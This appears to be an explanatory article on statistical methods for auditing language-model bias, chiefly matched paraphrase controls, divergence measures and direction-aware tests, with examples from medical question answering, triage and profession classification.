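If none of these checks reveals a slope, the model may really be insensitive to distance over the range tested, but the tester needs to report how large a slope the data rule out. For example, if accuracy is the same at the light and substantial levels and the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, the 95% interval still includes a loss of about 3 points.

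## Using equally large paraphrases as a control

Harmless rewording is also useful as a control in studies of other factors. Suppose a researcher changes the patient in a medical question from a man to a woman, and the model gives a different diagnosis. The patient's gender may have caused the change, or the model may be so unstable that any edit of that size could have changed its answer. The matched paraphrase baseline from *Compared to What?* helps tell these explanations apart by comparing the effect of the gender swap with that of harmless rewordings of the same size.

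The baseline is a control for counterfactual prompting, in which researchers change one factor in a prompt and attribute any change in the output to that factor.

### Why every edit is a compound treatment

Changing a patient's gender in a prompt requires changing words. Replacing "he" with "she" also changes how common the word is and which phrases it forms with the words around it. In causal inference, an intervention that combines the intended change with other changes is called a compound treatment.

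There are many ways to make the same intended change to a prompt. For example, a prompt can convey that a patient is a woman by stating it, using pronouns or giving a name. Treatment variation irrelevance is the assumption that all such versions have the same effect. If they don't, "the effect of gender" has no single value. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes a related problem in experiments on readers, where researchers can randomize which text people see but not the underlying feature whose effect they want to know.

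There is evidence that the versions differ. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an analysis of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same demographic group led to different conclusions about bias, sometimes about its direction.

*Compared to What?* compares the average effect of the targeted edits with the average effect of harmless ones. Researchers could also narrow the question to one exact edit, or repeat the experiment with many versions to see whether the effect holds. The paper's comparison shows only whether the gender swap changes the output more than a harmless edit of the same size. It doesn't isolate the effect of gender, because a paraphrase changes different words and has its own side effects.

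### Matching the size of the edit

The researchers measure size as edit distance in tokens, divided by the number of tokens in the original. They match each edit separately:

1. Calculate the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes the same share.
3. Measure the paraphrase. If it misses the target by more than 0.5 percentage points, report the measured share to the model and ask again, up to 50 attempts in all.
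4. If no attempt is close enough, keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

In one example, a 28-year-old woman writes that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the message's 58 tokens, or 1.7%. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

To check whether the size of a paraphrase matters, the researchers paraphrased 100 medical cases at five strengths, from 5% to 60% of tokens, and ran Llama 3.1 8B on them. The share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a visit. A light paraphrase would therefore be too lenient a control for a heavy edit. The results are also some evidence that instability grows with the amount of rewording, but the increase is only eight answers per question.

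### Gender swaps in medical questions

The first test used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, after the researchers removed those in which gender was clinically relevant. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of questions after a gender swap and on 14.1% after a matched paraphrase, a difference of about seven questions. Without the paraphrase control, the researchers could easily have reported that gender altered one diagnosis in seven.

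The result was less clear for a 70-billion-parameter version, which changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase (p = 0.038). This difference would not have remained significant after correction for all four tests in the experiment. But the smaller model's null result is also imprecise. Its p-value of 0.272 implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with gender swaps changing up to about 3 percentage points more answers than paraphrases. The two models may not differ much in how they respond to gender.

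### The reanalysis of MedPerturb

The researchers then returned to the claim in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) that gender and style influenced models more than human readers. For that study, Llama 3 8B edited patient summaries and online health questions in four ways. It swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of" (the "uncertain" edit), or added exclamations and words such as "really" (the "colorful" edit). Four models and 36 medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions about whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed tests or other resources.

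*Compared to What?* repeats the model part of this experiment with 100 cases and two Llama 3.1 models. It compares four edits with matched paraphrases on three questions and five measures, which makes 120 tests across the two models. Only five were significant after correction, all for the colorful edit on the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, that edit changed answers 17 percentage points more often than its paraphrase did. No test of gender was significant.

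Five significant results in 120 tests are limited evidence. The tests apply five measures to the same 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and all five significant results come from two of those combinations. Three of the measures, which account for 72 of the tests, also rarely detected real effects in the researchers' simulations.

The reanalysis also does not settle whether models are less stable than clinicians, because it has no human answers to paraphrased cases. A model that reacts to every edit could still be less stable than a doctor. However, Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability with mutual information, which shows how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the edited one, and this measure also depends on how evenly the answers are split. A reader who never changes an answer scores 0.69 after saying yes to half the cases, but only 0.06 after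 saying yes to 99% of them. The models recommended resources for nearly every patient and home care for almost none, so their low mutual information could partly reflect one-sided answers.

### Why divergence detects more than flip rate

Flip rate counts only changes in the final answer. If a model's probability of answering yes falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still yes, so the flip rate doesn't register the change. A divergence compares the probabilities themselves. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions P and Q is

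KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log (P(k) / Q(k))

where k runs over the possible answers. It has no upper limit, and swapping P and Q can change the result. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2, JSD runs from 0 to 1. The drop from 0.95 to 0.85 gives about 0.021. This invented example shows the probability of yes for four cases:

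| Case | Original | Gender swap | Paraphrase | JSD, swap | JSD, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.021 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.0001 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |

The gender swap lowers every probability by 0.10 but changes no answers. The paraphrase barely moves the probabilities, yet it changes one answer in four because case D was already close to 0.5. Judged by flip rate, the model would seem more sensitive to the paraphrase than to the swap. Average JSD gives the opposite result, at 0.013 for the swap and 0.0002 for the paraphrase.

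The researchers subtract each case's divergence under the paraphrase from its divergence under the targeted edit, then run a paired t-test on the differences. In their simulations, JSD and KL detected moderate effects that flip rate and mutual information nearly always missed. Part of that advantage comes from the extra information in the probabilities, since the simulated flip rates used only one random answer per prompt, and drawing more answers would narrow the gap.

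Divergence is harder to use when a model's probabilities are unavailable or when the answer is a long text, for which the probability of the next token means little. As an alternative, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes sampling many answers to each prompt and comparing their embeddings.

### A bias that survived the control

The researchers also tested the method where they expected to find a bias. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, half of them about women, and asked for each person's profession. The score y was the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse", which is positive when the model favours professor. For each biography, they compared the gender-swapped version with a matched paraphrase:

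y_swap − y_paraphrase = β × d + error

Here d is +1 if the swap made the person a woman and −1 if it made the person a man. A negative β means the model is less likely to output "professor" when the same biography describes a woman. If editing the text raised or lowered all the scores, that shift would largely cancel out, because there were equal numbers of swaps in each direction.

The estimate was −0.49 for the larger model and −0.52 for the smaller one, and both were highly significant. If the model gave both professions equal probability for a biography, a shift of −0.5 would lower the probability of professor from 50% to 38%. Few biographies were that close, since the scores had standard deviations of about 15 to 20, so the bias rarely changed an answer. For the larger model, gender swaps flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did.

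The method can therefore detect a small bias in one direction, but this experiment was about 45 times the size of the MedPerturb one. If the scores in both were equally variable, the standard error in this one would be almost seven times smaller. A bias as small as the one in the biographies could easily go unnoticed in 100 medical cases.

### When the amount of change is the same but the direction isn't

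Two edits can change the same number of answers but have very different consequences. In *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews (2026) swapped the patient's gender and first name in 9,346 cases. The urgency rating changed in 12.0% of cases for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 12.7% for Mistral-Small-3.2. With DeepSeek, the woman received the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man, while with Mistral the ratio was nearly even, at 0.92. If paraphrasing also changed 12% of ratings, comparing flip rates would detect no gender bias in either model, even though DeepSeek regularly gives women lower priority.

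Ignoring the direction of change is a serious problem for one of the null results in *Compared to What?*. The paper reanalyses DiscrimEval, a set of decision scenarios in which only the person's age, race or gender changes. When the person was Black instead of white, the log-odds of a yes from Llama 3.1 70B rose by an average of 1.00, enough to raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%. None of the 14 demographic changes produced significantly more change than a matched paraphrase, but the tests compared only the amount of change. Seventy paraphrases that push decisions up and down at random don't explain an average shift of 1.00 in one direction. The researchers had the scores to compare the average shifts directly but report only the unsigned tests.

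One-sided tests can also miss an effect in the opposite direction. In an experiment on pain treatment, the researchers tested only for bias against non-white patients. For GPT-2 Large, the comparison of Black and white patients gave p = 0.999, which they count as not significant. A test in the other direction would have given about 0.001, so the model appears to have favoured Black patients. A two-sided test is safer unless only one direction matters.

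### How good is the match?

Matching worked well for small edits. For the gender edits in MedPerturb, 98% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of their target. The style edits were much harder to match because they were larger, with the median edit changing 57% of the tokens for the uncertain style and 53% for the colorful style. When the target was above 20%, only 43 of 196 paraphrases were close enough, and the others fell short by an average of 27 percentage points.

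The researchers argue that these shortfalls can't explain their null results, since a paraphrase that changes too little makes the targeted edit's effect look larger by comparison. The shortfalls could have helped the colorful edit reach significance, but the researchers consider this unlikely because half of its paraphrases achieved at least 97% of their target. This defence is reasonable, but it only addresses the size of the changes.

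However, edits of equal size can change style or meaning by different amounts. The colorful version of the message about sneezing required 222 token edits, and the paraphrase closest in size required 142. The colorful version was supposed to make the patient sound more expressive, while the paraphrase is much more formal than the original. The paraphrase also says that the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab", a clinical detail missing from the original. Even the one-word change from "somewhat" to "fairly" slightly alters how bad the pain sounds, whereas the gender swap doesn't change the symptoms. A short medical message may contain little to paraphrase except medical information.

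The researchers acknowledge that their paraphrases may change the meaning. This would make paraphrasing look more disruptive than it is and a real effect of gender harder to detect. They therefore describe a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from paraphrasing, rather than proof that the factor has no effect.

They also tried two other controls, one of which adds an irrelevant sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment", to the start of the prompt. With this control, gender edits still showed no significant effect, but several style edits did. The added sentence changes far fewer tokens than the style edits do, so the size of the style edits may account for much of the difference.

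The other control is to rerun the original prompt and measure how much the answers vary. With ten answers per prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded this noise floor, including two gender swaps on the larger model. Twelve of those 14 showed no significant effect when compared with the matched paraphrases. If rerunning had been the only control, general sensitivity to wording might therefore have explained many of the effects found. But the two analyses used different statistics, and the paraphrase comparison was more demanding, so the researchers don't attribute the whole difference to the choice of control.

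A control can match the edit more closely when the edit is a single word. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) compares "White" and "Black" with the neutral word "standing" in the same position. Across five models, the average change in score was +0.025 for "White", +0.102 for "Black" and −0.008 for "standing", so inserting a word doesn't by itself explain the racial effects. Several neutral words would make a better control, because any one of them can have its own effect on the score. For names, *EQUITRIAGE* includes swaps that keep the suggested race and gender the same, such as "Keisha" for "Aaliyah".

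### Running the comparison

The researchers have released their method as a Python package, cfprompt. Someone using it, or building a similar test, could proceed as follows:

1. Choose cases in which the factor shouldn't affect the answer. Before running the model, decide which direction of bias would matter and how large a difference would be too small to worry about.
2. Make the targeted edit in more than one way, for example with pronouns in one version and several different names in others.
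3. Measure each edit and write at least three paraphrases of the same size. *Compared to What?* uses one per edit, which gives little idea of how much paraphrases vary. The paraphrases should leave the factor unchanged and, where possible, alter the same kind of word in a similar position.
4. Check the meaning of the paraphrases as carefully as for any other variant. If an edit is too large to match, report it separately.
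5. Rerun the original prompts and include an edit that should have an effect. *Compared to What?* swaps the gender and asks "Is this patient male?", which changed 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers. An effect that large is easy to detect, so it is better to plant effects of several known sizes, as Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did in a study of names in hiring, lending and medical triage.
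6. Calculate the divergence for each case if the probabilities are available, and sample repeatedly if they aren't. In both cases, record the direction of each change as well as its size.
7. Compare the targeted edit with its paraphrases case by case, and correct for the number of tests. It isn't enough to test each against the original and note that both are significant, because one effect could still be much larger.
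8. Report the flip rates, the average shift in each direction and their confidence intervals. If there is no significant difference, say how large an effect the data rule out. In their audit of pain management, Young and Matthews could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale, but in their first study they couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.
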